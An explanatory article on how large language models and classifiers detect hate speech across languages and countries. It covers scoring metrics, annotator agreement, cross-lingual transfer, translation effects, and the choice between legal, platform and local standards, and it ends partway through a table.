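# Testing how well large language models detect hate speech across languages and regions

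## Hate speech detection with language models and how it is scored

Hate speech detection is the task of deciding from a post's text whether it attacks people for who they are. Large platforms have too many posts to check by hand, so software has to flag posts for moderators or remove them outright. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a random sample from a single day on which Twitter users posted about 375 million tweets and retweets. Researchers increasingly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to detect hate speech. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), a study of 14 languages, notes this trend and adds that the task is difficult because what counts as hate depends on context and human readers also disagree about it.

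### Hate speech and offensive language

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and national laws and platform rules differ. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it broadly as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group because of an identity factor such as religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, gender, disability or sexual orientation. The target must be people, and the definition excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders or tenets of faith. It therefore covers a post that calls a religion's believers vermin but not one that calls their doctrine absurd.

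Offensive language is insult or profanity that does not attack anyone for their group identity. In *HATEDAY*, annotators marked the tweet "Venezuelans are useless", translated from Spanish, as hateful because it degrades people for their national origin. They marked "Stop spewing rubbish, fool", a tweet from Nigeria, as offensive because it insults one person without referring to a group. Detectors easily confuse the two categories, and offensive posts are more common than hateful ones. In *HATEDAY*, they were 2.5 times as common in French and 19 times as common in Portuguese.

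Small changes in the definition of hate speech can greatly change how much of it is found. The *HATEDAY* annotators accepted political groups as targets, so "Greens are vermin" counted as hate, and they found 1.0% of German tweets hateful. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) labelled tweets from the same day using Twitter's own policy, which protects groups defined by characteristics such as race, religion or gender, but not by party. Under that policy, 74 of 30,000 German tweets were hateful, about 0.25%. Political hate had made up 66% of German hate in *HATEDAY*, so the difference in definition probably explains most of the drop.

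### Three kinds of detector

A fine-tuned classifier is a general language model, usually a small one, that has been trained further on posts labelled by people. Most of those in *HATEDAY* build on BERT, a model with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The classifier scores how hateful each post is, and the user chooses the threshold above which a post is flagged. Building a classifier requires suitable labelled posts, and Tonneau and colleagues found no public classifier made for Kenya.

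Scoring services supply the same kind of number over the internet without releasing the model behind it. The best known is Perspective API, from Google's unit Jigsaw. It scores a text on several attributes, of which "Identity Attack" comes closest to hate speech. According to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw will shut the service down after December 31, 2026 and will not help users move to another tool. In the 2026 Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues, Perspective ranked tweets better than any public fine-tuned classifier in eleven of twelve language and country samples. Nobody will be able to rerun those results after the shutdown.

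A prompted large language model needs no labelled posts. The user writes an instruction in ordinary language, adds the post and reads the reply. This is called zero-shot prompting if the instruction contains no labelled examples. The *HATEDAY* prompt introduces the text with "Here is a social media post", followed by "Classify this post as 'hateful' or 'non-hateful'" and an instruction to give only the class. For the tweet about Venezuelans, the correct answer is "hateful". For the 2026 audit, the team gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a longer prompt with a definition, a list of typical forms such as dehumanisation, and a rule that general profanity is not hate. The model had to answer 1 for hate and 0 for anything else.

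*Evaluation of Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models and Geographical Contextualization* (Hossain, Roy and Das, 2025) includes a real tweet that mocked liberals with a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. The model Llama 2 classified it as hate speech, which matched the human label. After GPT-4 reworded the tweet to mock "clueless thinkers", Llama 2 changed its answer to non-hate. Hossain and colleagues count this change as an error, but the new wording contains no slur and names no identity group, so the second answer looks correct under the UN definition.

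*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also lists systems that translate posts before classifying them and systems that use a model's internal representations instead of its replies.

A one-word reply gives the user no threshold to adjust. In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau and colleagues worked around this by running each prompt three times and using the share of "hateful" replies as the score. This score has only four possible values, so thousands of tweets tie. Fine-tuned classifiers and Perspective beat the prompted models in that study, but the coarse scale may have contributed to this. The two prompted models were also small models from 2024, chosen to save computing power.

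### Scores for detectors

Every score for a detector starts from a comparison between its answers and the labels that people gave. Suppose that a detector classifies 1,000 posts, of which people judged 20 hateful:

| | Detector: hateful | Detector: not hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: hateful | 15 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 20 |
| People: not hateful | 30 (false positives) | 950 (true negatives) | 980 |

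Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 96.5% here. It is a poor guide because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 98%. Researchers therefore prefer to measure performance on the hateful posts separately.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (P) | Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 15/45 = 0.33 |
| Recall (R) | Share of hateful posts that the detector flags | 15/20 = 0.75 |
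| False negative rate | Share of hateful posts that the detector misses, 1 − R | 5/20 = 0.25 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.46 |
| Macro-F1 | F1 for hateful posts and F1 for non-hateful posts, averaged | (0.46 + 0.98)/2 = 0.72 |

Low precision means that a platform removes harmless speech, and a high false negative rate means that hate speech stays up. F1 falls when either precision or recall is low, but does not show which. When hate speech is rare, macro-F1 can make a detector look better than it is. In the example, the easy non-hateful class raises the score to 0.72 even though two-thirds of the detector's flags are wrong.

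Recall can be misleading on its own. Hossain and colleagues tested three models on 1,000 comments and reported the best recall, 70.6%, for Codellama, which correctly flagged 353 hateful comments. They also reported an accuracy of 35.3%, or 353 correct answers in 1,000, which leaves no correct answers for the non-hateful comments. Either Codellama flagged all of those comments as hateful, or there was an error in the scoring.

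Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful. The detector in the example flags 75% of hateful posts and about 3% of harmless ones. With those rates fixed, precision rises from 0.33 to 0.96 if half of the test posts are hateful. It falls to about 0.07 at a prevalence of 0.29%, the average across eight languages in the 2026 audit.

Average precision suits detectors that return a score. Posts are ranked from the highest score to the lowest. As the threshold for flagging a post is lowered, recall rises with each hateful post flagged, while precision tends to fall as harmless posts are flagged too. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. It is commonly computed by averaging the precision at the rank of each hateful post. If the only three hateful posts are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and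 the average precision is 0.72.

Average precision is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly equal to the prevalence of hate for a random one, so it has to be interpreted relative to that prevalence. The best detector for Arabic in the 2026 audit reached 0.08. Only 76 of 30,000 Arabic tweets were hateful, so this is about thirty times the chance level, but it is still much too low for automatic removal. GPT-5.1 returned only a 1 or a 0 rather than a score, so Tonneau and colleagues reported its precision and recall instead of average precision. It caught much of the hate, but its precision was very low.

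### Agreement between annotators

The human labels need a score of their own, because people disagree about hate. Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy: two annotators who mark nearly everything as harmless will agree nearly always. Chance-corrected measures allow for this. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of posts on which the two agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same overall rate of "hateful" labels but handed them out at random. Treat the detector in the table above as one annotator and the people as the other. Then p_o is 0.965, p_e is 0.9368, and kappa is only 0.45.

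Krippendorff's alpha is α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of annotators and can be calculated with missing labels, which makes it convenient when different people label different posts. Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa, covers three or more annotators when every post gets the same number of labels. All of these measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement at chance level.

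Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the material. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) reports alphas from 0.344 in Singapore to 0.462 in the United States for the same posts labelled in five countries. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, but on short sentences designed to be clearly hateful or clearly harmless. Where agreement is low, some of what looks like detector error is really disagreement among the annotators.

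### Language and country

Researchers usually report these scores by language, which can hide large differences between countries. People speak English in over 50 countries, as Lee and colleagues point out, and they do not all interpret a post the same way. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paki", which is a neutral short form of "Pakistani" in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. A single score for English averages over both readings. Basque and Icelandic each fairly reliably indicate one cultural setting. For languages that don't, such as English, Arabic and Spanish, the better unit is a geo-cultural context, meaning a language paired with a country, such as English in Nigeria.

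A country is still a coarse unit. Singapore has Chinese, Malay and Indian communities, and Lee and colleagues note that their design does not account for possible differences between them.

### Three meanings of "region-aware"

A claim that a model is sensitive to region can refer to any of three abilities, and most tests measure only one of them.

Hossain and colleagues prompted the model to say whether a comment is hate speech and which of five regions, including India, China and the Arab world, it comes from. Naming the correct region shows that the model picked up clues in the text, but not that it would have judged the comment differently had it come from elsewhere.

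Detecting hate speech also requires knowing local words and targets. Ng and colleagues wrote functional tests, sets of short sentences that each check one ability, for countries in Southeast Asia. Local experts chose the groups to insert into the sentences, using national legislation as a guide, so people living with HIV appear in the tests for the Philippines and Vietnam but not Indonesia. A model that does well on these tests knows which words hurt which groups. But each sentence has only one right answer, so the tests can't measure whether the model would adapt its judgement to a different country.

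The last ability is judging by the local standard, under which the same post can have different right answers in different countries. Lee and colleagues used the majority vote in each country as its country label, then compared models' answers with those labels, with and without a country cue (a phrase in the prompt that names the country). In *Hate Personified*, Masud, Singh and colleagues (2024) also added geographical signals to prompts and checked whether the answers moved closer to regional opinion. Only this ability makes a model region-aware in the strict sense. A model is region-blind if it gives a post the same label whatever the country. For example, it might recognise that a post comes from Lagos and understand the ethnic insult in it, but still apply an American standard.

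Country labels do not perfectly isolate the local standard. One British post in Lee and colleagues' collection uses "pikey", a slur for Travellers. Majorities in the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa called the post hateful, but the Australian majority did not. The Australians may have found the word tolerable or may not have known it.

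## Why detection is worse in languages other than English

A model that finds most hate speech in English can do much worse in another language. In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with zero-shot prompts on posts in 14 languages. Its macro-F1 score, out of 100, was 82 for English, 75 for Spanish, 53 for Bengali and 45 for Urdu. Such gaps have several causes, which tend to occur together because a language with little text online usually has few labelled posts as well.

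### Little text in pretraining

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict words from very large amounts of text, and English dominates that text. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Nicholas and Bhatia found in 2023 that the multilingual models used for moderation were trained on far more English than other languages and worked substantially better in it. If a Hausa insult appears only a few times in the training text, the model has little chance to learn whom it hurts.

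For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and had native speakers label them as hateful, abusive or neutral. They then fine-tuned several models with different pretraining. AfriBERTa, whose pretraining text included nothing in Arabic script, scored 30 on Algerian Arabic, while AfroXLMR scored 61. The 716 Algerian training posts were too few to make up for the missing script. Moroccan Arabic had 3,240 training posts, some of them in Latin letters, and the models' scores were closer, at 68 and 80 respectively.

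Leaving a language out of pretraining does not always lower scores much. AfroXLMR was not pretrained on Tigrinya or Twi, yet it scored within two points of a later version that was. Pretraining on Amharic, a related language that uses the same script, may explain the Tigrinya result.

### Few labelled posts

The public datasets that Bokaei and colleagues used contain 360,494 posts in English, 7,000 in Persian and 5,014 in Malay. Some widely spoken languages have attracted almost no research. For *Unseen Harm* (2026), Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of a workshop on online abuse. More than 100 dealt with English, but none was devoted to Urdu, which has 246 million speakers, or to Bengali.

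Building a dataset is also harder in these languages. Of the languages in *AfriHate*, Twitter's data service supported only Amharic and Tigrinya, so Muhammad and colleagues had to search for the others by keyword, location and account. They asked native speakers for hateful words, and social media influencers passed the request on to their followers. Existing software for identifying languages made many errors on African social media posts, so the team built its own. The usual crowdsourcing sites had no suitable annotators, so the team recruited and trained native speakers.

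Some languages still had few hateful posts. The Yorùbá data has 150 among 4,879 tweets. Each test set contains at least 100 posts of every class, which leaves at most 50 hateful Yorùbá posts for training. A model fine-tuned on Yorùbá alone had an F1 of only 7 on the hateful class. The number of examples doesn't fully explain this score, because the same kind of model reached 69 on Zulu, which had just 147 hateful posts. Perhaps hateful Zulu tweets repeat the same words more often than Yorùbá ones.

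### Training on one language and classifying another

Researchers try to get around the shortage of labels with cross-lingual transfer. They train a multilingual model on labelled posts in one language and use it to classify posts in another. This can work because the model represents similar meanings in similar ways across languages, so part of what it learns from English posts attacking migrants should carry over to German ones.

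*When Does Hate Transfer?* tests this idea in 14 languages. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber took one or more public datasets for each language and reduced the labels to hateful and non-hateful. Where there was enough data, they sampled about 4,500 hateful and 4,500 non-hateful posts per language, so that English would not score higher just because it had more data. Persian, Hindi, Malay, Korean and Chinese had fewer posts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on each language and tested every copy on all 14, which gave a 14 by 14 matrix of macro-F1 scores. They also trained models on all the languages together and on groups of languages that had transferred well to one another.

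| Test language | GPT-4o, zero-shot | LLaMA-3-8B trained on the same language | Trained on all 14 | Trained on its cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82 | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| French | 77 | 94 | 96 | 96 |
| Arabic | 64 | 91 | 87 | 93 |
| Spanish | 75 | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| German | 75 | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Turkish | 71 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Hindi | 67 | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Urdu | 45 | 85 | 88 | 90 |
| Indonesian | 65 | 82 | 84 | 85 |
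| Persian | 55 | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Bengali | 53 | 79 | 66 | 83 |
| Malay | 56 | 78 | 62 | 80 |
| Chinese | 67 | 75 | 72 | 78 |
| Korean | 60 | 75 | 71 | 75 |

Training on labelled posts in the target language greatly improves detection. On Urdu, a prompted GPT-4o scores 45, while a much smaller model trained on Urdu posts scores 85. Part of this gain comes from learning how the Urdu annotators used their labels, which a zero-shot prompt cannot convey.

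A model trained on one language usually does worse on another than a model trained on that language, but not always. The model trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, and the one trained on Arabic scored 80 on Persian, both matching models trained on the test language. Training on English transferred fairly well to French (78) and Spanish (74) but poorly to Persian (56). The weakest pairs were hardly useful, with the model trained on Chinese scoring 38 on Arabic. Results also depended on the direction of transfer. The model trained on Indonesian scored 78 on Malay, while the one trained on Malay scored only 63 on Indonesian, perhaps because the Malay dataset is smaller.

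By inspecting the matrix, the authors found five clusters of languages that transfer well to one another:

- Persian, Arabic, Urdu and Indonesian
- Urdu, Hindi and Bengali
- Indonesian and Malay
- Korean and Chinese
- French, Spanish, English and German

Training on a cluster of languages gave better results than training on a single language for 12 of the 14 languages. The gains in the table average 2.9 points, although the paper's text gives 5.62. The lower figure is more plausible, since repeat experiments with two of Google's Gemma models gave average gains of 2.4 and 2.1. Some of these gains are based on few posts. The Persian test set has 230 posts, so its three-point gain amounts to roughly seven of them.

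Training on all 14 languages together improved detection in English, French and Spanish but lowered scores in Persian and Malay by 16 points each. The difference in dataset sizes seems to explain only a little of that drop. When Bokaei and colleagues trained on exactly 2,000 posts from each language, Hindi recovered most of what it had lost in the full pool, but Persian still fell by 13 points and Malay by 15. The Persian training set has only 2,060 posts, so the balanced pool included almost all of them, and adding the other 13 languages still made the model worse at Persian.

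Bokaei and colleagues looked for properties that predict good transfer across 182 pairs of different languages. They measured linguistic similarity by comparing lists of grammatical and family features, and it had the strongest rank correlation with the transfer scores, at 0.46. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap in the years the two datasets were collected and only −0.19 for difference in dataset size. A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Arabic and Indonesian both transfer well to Persian, although the three belong to different language families. From reading examples, Bokaei and colleagues hypothesize that shared culture may account for some of this, since Arabic and Persian posts, for instance, express similar outrage at religious hypocrisy.

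Differences between the datasets may also explain the weaker detection. The Arabic posts date from 2016 to 2018 and the Malay ones from 2022 and 2023. Most of the data comes from Twitter, but the Chinese posts come from the general web. The labels also differ. English and French share one labelling scheme, which alone could make transfer between them look good. The Persian dataset counts attacks on political beliefs and appearance as hate speech, while the Malay one labels a complaint about cars that squeeze motorcyclists on the road as hateful. Doubtful labels may therefore explain some of the low Malay scores.

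Consistent labelling may also explain why pooling worked better in *AfriHate*, where one project labelled all the posts with the same three classes. When Muhammad and colleagues trained a single model on all 15 African languages, the average score rose from 76.5 to 78.2, and F1 on hateful Zulu posts rose from 69 to 80.

### Slang, taboo words and allusions

When a model is trained on one language and tested on another, it detects open abuse best. Bokaei and colleagues found that a model trained only on Persian recognised a French post telling a "filthy race" to die as hate speech. Their Spanish-trained model caught crude Chinese insults against feminists but missed a remark that the Yang family had ruined an emperor's reputation, a historical allusion that disparages women. The Korean-trained model did much better on such posts. The Urdu-trained model often missed sarcasm in Bengali posts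 that the Bengali-trained model caught.

Models can also miss an insult because its words look harmless. *X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) asked people and models to mark the words that make a post hateful. One Hindi post translates as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." The annotators marked "dogs" and the Hindi expressions for feeling offended and barking, which are very offensive in this use. GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and a Mistral model all marked only "dogs". A model can still label this post correctly from that word alone, but it would probably fail on a post that used the idioms without it.

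Some words mean different things in different parts of a country. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria and can be an insult in the south. *AfriHate* collected its first Hausa sample by searching for keywords thought to be abusive, but words like this filled the sample with neutral tweets, such as greetings between friends.

### Dialect, spelling and code-mixing

Arabic speakers often write online in their regional dialect, while much of the available training text is in Modern Standard Arabic. Large models can still do well on dialect. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Arabic Dialects*, Fallatah (2025) tested four models on 1,600 tweets from Saudi datasets, half of them offensive. GPT-4o had an F1 of 83 without examples and 86 with three, compared with 71 for a ready-made classifier for toxic Arabic. Fallatah still found errors involving dialect words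 and implied hate. The labels separate offensive tweets from the rest, which is easier than separating hate from ordinary insults.

Spelling also varies. Many people write Urdu in Latin letters, and *Efficient Adaptation of LLMs for Hate Speech Detection in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a lack of good labelled data for this form, known as Roman Urdu. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores generally fell when the Danish letters æ, ø and å were replaced with ae, oe and aa. A Danish reader would still understand the altered text easily.

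Code-mixing, the use of two languages in one post, causes larger problems. In *Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech*, Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro (2025) collected TikTok and YouTube comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures who often attract abuse. They sorted the comments into five groups: plain English, English mixed with a local language, Amharic, Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya. Each group had 500 hateful and 500 non-hateful comments. Given English prompts with six labelled examples, GPT-4o caught 86% of the hateful comments in plain English but only 15% of those in mixed English. It caught 21% in Amharic, 32% in Tigrinya and 8% in Afaan Oromo.

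The other models did no better in the three Ethiopian languages. The best accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Mistral-7B had the highest F1 for Amharic, 67.3, because it flagged nearly every comment, and flagging all of them would have scored 66.7. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones, although Ibrahim and colleagues ran the largest in a compressed form that seemed to hurt performance most in the Ethiopian languages.

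This benchmark probably makes the models look worse than they are. One of them labelled only 36.5% of the Tigrigna comments correctly, which is too far below 50% to be the result of guessing. Several rows of the results table are also identical for different models, which suggests errors in the scoring or reporting. GPT-4o reached an F1 of 68 on hateful Amharic tweets in *AfriHate*, where it was given twenty examples, compared with 30 in the Ethiopian benchmark. The posts and prompts differ, so we can't be sure from either score how well GPT-4o detects hate in Amharic.

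### Loss of meaning in translation

Translating posts into English can remove the offence, so it may not help even when a model is strongest in English. In the English version of the Hindi post about dogs, "feels offended" is a polite phrase, and a classifier given only the translation cannot recover the insult.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues measured how often translating a post into English changes the label a model gives it. Five models labelled about 4,500 posts from Urdu datasets as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and for 31.6% with Qwen-2.5, a small open model. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts were labelled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English, which the researchers call "missed in Urdu". Most changes were of other kinds. The small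 open models in particular often labelled a post hateful or offensive in Urdu but normal in translation.

These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy. When the two labels differ, the study does not establish which is right, so a post "missed in Urdu" could be a harmless one that sounds worse in translation.

Test results on translated posts also depend partly on the translation software. On a sample of 125 posts, three closed models changed 12 to 15% of their labels when Google Translate translated the posts into English, and 19 to 25% when NLLB, an open translation model, did.

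Translation still helps in some cases. Dey and colleagues (2024) found that prompts with English translations worked better than prompts in the original language for three low-resource South Asian languages. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025), in *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, tested a prompt that told the model to translate the post before classifying it. On real posts, it was the best zero-shot prompt in only three of 31 combinations of model and language. The languages in that study, which include Spanish, French and Turkish, have more resources than the ones Dey and colleagues studied. Translation probably helps only when the model handles the original language badly and the translator handles it well.

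### Prompting and fine-tuning by language

Anyone building a detector for a new language has to choose between prompting an existing model and collecting labels to fine-tune one. Ghorbanpour and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages. They prompted four open models, including LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In some prompts they only asked whether a post was hateful, while in others they added a definition, asked for step-by-step reasoning or gave the model the role of a moderator. Some prompts also included up to five labelled examples. They also fine-tuned two smaller multilingual classifiers on each dataset. They tested all the models on real posts and, except in Turkish, on functional tests. The table gives the best macro-F1 for each approach.

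| Language | Real posts, fine-tuned | Real posts, prompted | Functional tests, fine-tuned | Functional tests, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 83 | 69 | 68 | 87 |
| Turkish | 93 | 82 | – | – |
| Hindi | 59 | 55 | 25 | 66 |
| Italian | 80 | 77 | 54 | 84 |
| German | 80 | 78 | 74 | 90 |
| Arabic | 70 | 71 | 25 | 72 |
| Portuguese | 73 | 74 | 59 | 87 |
| French | 52 | 56 | 27 | 85 |

On real posts, fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting in Spanish and Turkish, and narrowly did so in Hindi, Italian and German. Prompting did slightly better in the other three languages. The prompted scores are the best of many attempts, so they overstate what a user with no labelled posts could expect, because that user could not know which prompt to pick.

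Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning on every functional test, usually by a wide margin. The fine-tuned classifiers for Hindi, Arabic and French had a macro-F1 near 25, well below what guessing would give, which suggests that they gave nearly every test sentence the same label. They had learned the topics and labelling habits of one dataset, which helped on posts from that dataset but not on sentences written for another purpose. Their lead over prompting on real posts could therefore shrink on posts from a different platform or year.

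Fine-tuning does not need many labeled posts to catch up with prompting. In the three languages for which Ghorbanpour and colleagues report the crossover point, prompting was competitive only up to 100–200 training posts in Spanish, 300–400 in Hindi and 600–700 in German. But hateful posts are rare, so finding enough of them may mean reading many thousands of posts.

The African results also favour fine-tuning on average. Muhammad and colleagues report average scores of about 62 for GPT-4o without examples, about 71 with twenty, and 78 for the best fine-tuned model. Results varied widely between languages. On hateful posts alone, the fine-tuned model led GPT-4o 72 to 38 in Xhosa and 73 to 41 in Hausa. GPT-4o led 71 to 56 in Algerian Arabic and 53 to 12 in Yorùbá, which had hardly any hateful posts to train on.

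Adl Zarabi and colleagues found that open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters could beat fine-tuned BERT classifiers on Danish posts without being fine-tuned themselves. But the BERT classifiers were weak, and the one that scored best on balanced data marked every post as offensive. With fine-tuning, the open models reached an F1 of 84 when half of the test posts were offensive, but at most 70 when 13% were, which is the dataset's natural rate.

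The Danish study also shows that a formatting problem can be mistaken for a failure to detect hate. When a model did not answer in the required form, the scoring software counted the post as not offensive. Such replies made up 21.5% of all the "not offensive" answers. With one prompt, 96% of the replies from Google's Gemma 2 were unusable. Models may follow instructions less reliably in a language they handle less well, so a low score can result from unusable answers.

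*Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) made a larger comparison, testing 17 models on 5,000 Bangla (Bengali) comments from X, Facebook and YouTube. Half of the comments were neutral, and the rest each had one of five labels: sexual harassment, offensive, violence, harmful or propaganda. F1 ranged from about 20 to 55, depending on the model and the identity that the prompt told it to adopt. Model size was a poor predictor of F1. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 43 to 45, barely more than the 42 to 44 of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. Some models also gave inconsistent answers when the identity changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as a "journalist" and as "not a journalist" differed in 31% of cases.

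The low F1 scores are weaker evidence of poor hate detection than they seem. Llama 3.3 had a Cohen's kappa of about 0.75 with the human labels, which is good agreement. Much of the difficulty was probably in distinguishing the five harmful labels. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues merged or removed labels, and rose most when they dropped "offensive". The labels also cover more than hate speech. In one comment labelled as violence, the writer demands that a man named Papon be beaten with shoes but mentions no identity group. The study has no English test for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the problem is due to Bangla.

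### Whether the gap has narrowed

Among small open models, the gap between English and other languages has narrowed. Bokaei and colleagues tested two generations of Google's Gemma at the same size, 4 billion parameters, with zero-shot prompts on the same posts. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, scores rose by only two points for English and by 6 to 15 points for the other 13 languages. The other languages' average gap with English shrank from 31 points to 23.

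| Language | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 | Points behind English with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85 | 87 | – |
| French | 69 | 78 | 9 |
| German | 70 | 78 | 9 |
| Spanish | 67 | 76 | 11 |
| Arabic | 59 | 67 | 20 |
| Chinese | 52 | 64 | 23 |
| Hindi | 56 | 64 | 23 |
| Persian | 58 | 64 | 23 |
| Bengali | 54 | 60 | 27 |
| Malay | 51 | 58 | 29 |
| Turkish | 46 | 58 | 29 |
| Indonesian | 40 | 55 | 32 |
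| Korean | 43 | 55 | 32 |
| Urdu | 38 | 50 | 37 |

Detection improved most in Indonesian, followed by Turkish, Urdu, Korean and Chinese. It improved least in Persian, Bengali and Malay. English had less room to improve, which accounts for some of the narrowing. The posts are also public and mostly several years old, so some of them may have been in the newer model's pretraining data.

There is less evidence on large closed models. In the Urdu study by Kara-Isitt and colleagues, using a large model rather than a small one made more difference than using a newer one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed their labels after translation about half as often as the two small open models, but the two newer closed models had no clear advantage over GPT-4o. With Google's translations of the 125-post sample, GPT-4o and Claude each changed 12.0% of their labels, and Gemini changed 15.2%.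 The sample was too small to reveal a modest improvement, and more capable models have appeared since.

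## Deciding whether law, platform rules or local opinion defines hate

The human labels behind a score such as GPT-4o's 45 on Urdu follow some standard of what is hateful. Test designers can take that standard from a country's law, a platform's rules or local opinion. A post can be hateful by one standard and acceptable by another.

*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) discusses a German post that calls ethnic Germans "potatoes", a slang insult, and a subhuman race that should be wiped out. The post is hate speech under the UN definition because it attacks people for their origin. In von Cossel's analysis, however, it is not punishable under Section 130(1) of the German Criminal Code, which covers incitement to hatred. That section protects ethnic Germans as well as minorities, and the post calls for violence, but the section also requires that a post be suited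 to disturbing the public peace. Von Cossel concludes that this one is not, because a demographic majority faces no realistic threat of exclusion.

### Local words, targets and protected groups

A word can change meaning between places, as "Paki" does between Pakistan and the United Kingdom. The target of an insult can also be local. A caste name used as an insult in India may mean nothing to an annotator in Chile, who would then label the post harmless. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) quotes a policy for OpenAI's moderation service that lists caste among the grounds of hate. Such a rule solves only part of the problem, because a model still has to recognise the caste name.

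Countries also differ in the groups they protect. The local experts whom Ng and colleagues consulted for *SEAHateCheck* proposed these categories:

| Protected category | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines | Singapore | Thailand | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ethnicity, race or origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gender or sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
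| Disability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People living with HIV | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Vulnerable workers | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |

According to the paper's text, all six countries share the disability category, which contradicts the table's "No" for Indonesia. The table also records the experts' judgement rather than summarising the law. Their sources include laws that are not mainly about speech, such as the Philippines' act on indigenous peoples' rights and charter for disabled persons, and Vietnam's labour code. Ng and colleagues call their reliance on existing laws a major limitation, because laws lag behind changes in which groups are vulnerable.

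Platform rules vary in a similar way. *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) collects eleven definitions from the Canadian Criminal Code, Canadian human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. Most describe very similar conduct and differ mainly in whom they protect. Race and gender are commonly protected, while veteran status and serious disease rarely are.

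### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Once designers have chosen a standard, annotators turn it into labels. In prescriptive annotation, they apply a written rule regardless of their own opinion of it. The 2026 Twitter audit used Twitter's own policy as the rule. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view of a post, and the designers treat their disagreements as information about the population.

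Prescriptive labels show whether a model applies a particular rule correctly, but not whether the rule is good or whether local people find a post hateful. If two annotators disagree, at least one has misapplied the rule or the rule is unclear, so designers can train annotators better or clarify the wording.

Descriptive labels show how opinion is distributed and how closely a model's output matches it. No answer counts as wrong, so these labels can't settle whether a platform should remove a post. They also depend on who the annotators are. If seven in ten annotators call a post harmless, the majority label leaves out the view of the other three, who may be the only ones from the group the post attacks.

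Some projects give annotators only a loose definition of hate speech and rely on their judgement. When annotators disagree, it is hard to tell whether they interpreted the wording differently or hold different values.

A written rule does not guarantee that annotators will agree. In *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022) split the legal assessment into simpler questions, such as which group a post targets and what it does to that group, so that people without legal training could label posts consistently. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.52 to 0.70 on the target and the conduct, but only 0.33 to 0.43 on whether the post was punishable, according to Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) in *Hate Speech According to the Law*.

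Korre and colleagues found similar difficulty among people with legal training. They selected 100 English tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful towards women or immigrants. Three volunteers judged whether each tweet was prosecutable under the laws of Greece, Italy and the United Kingdom, reading the Greek and Italian laws in English translation. One was a doctoral candidate in criminal law, one was a master's student in criminology, and one held a master's degree in European law. Each spent about ten hours on the task.

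| Law | Average kappa | All three: prosecutable | Two of three | One of three | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
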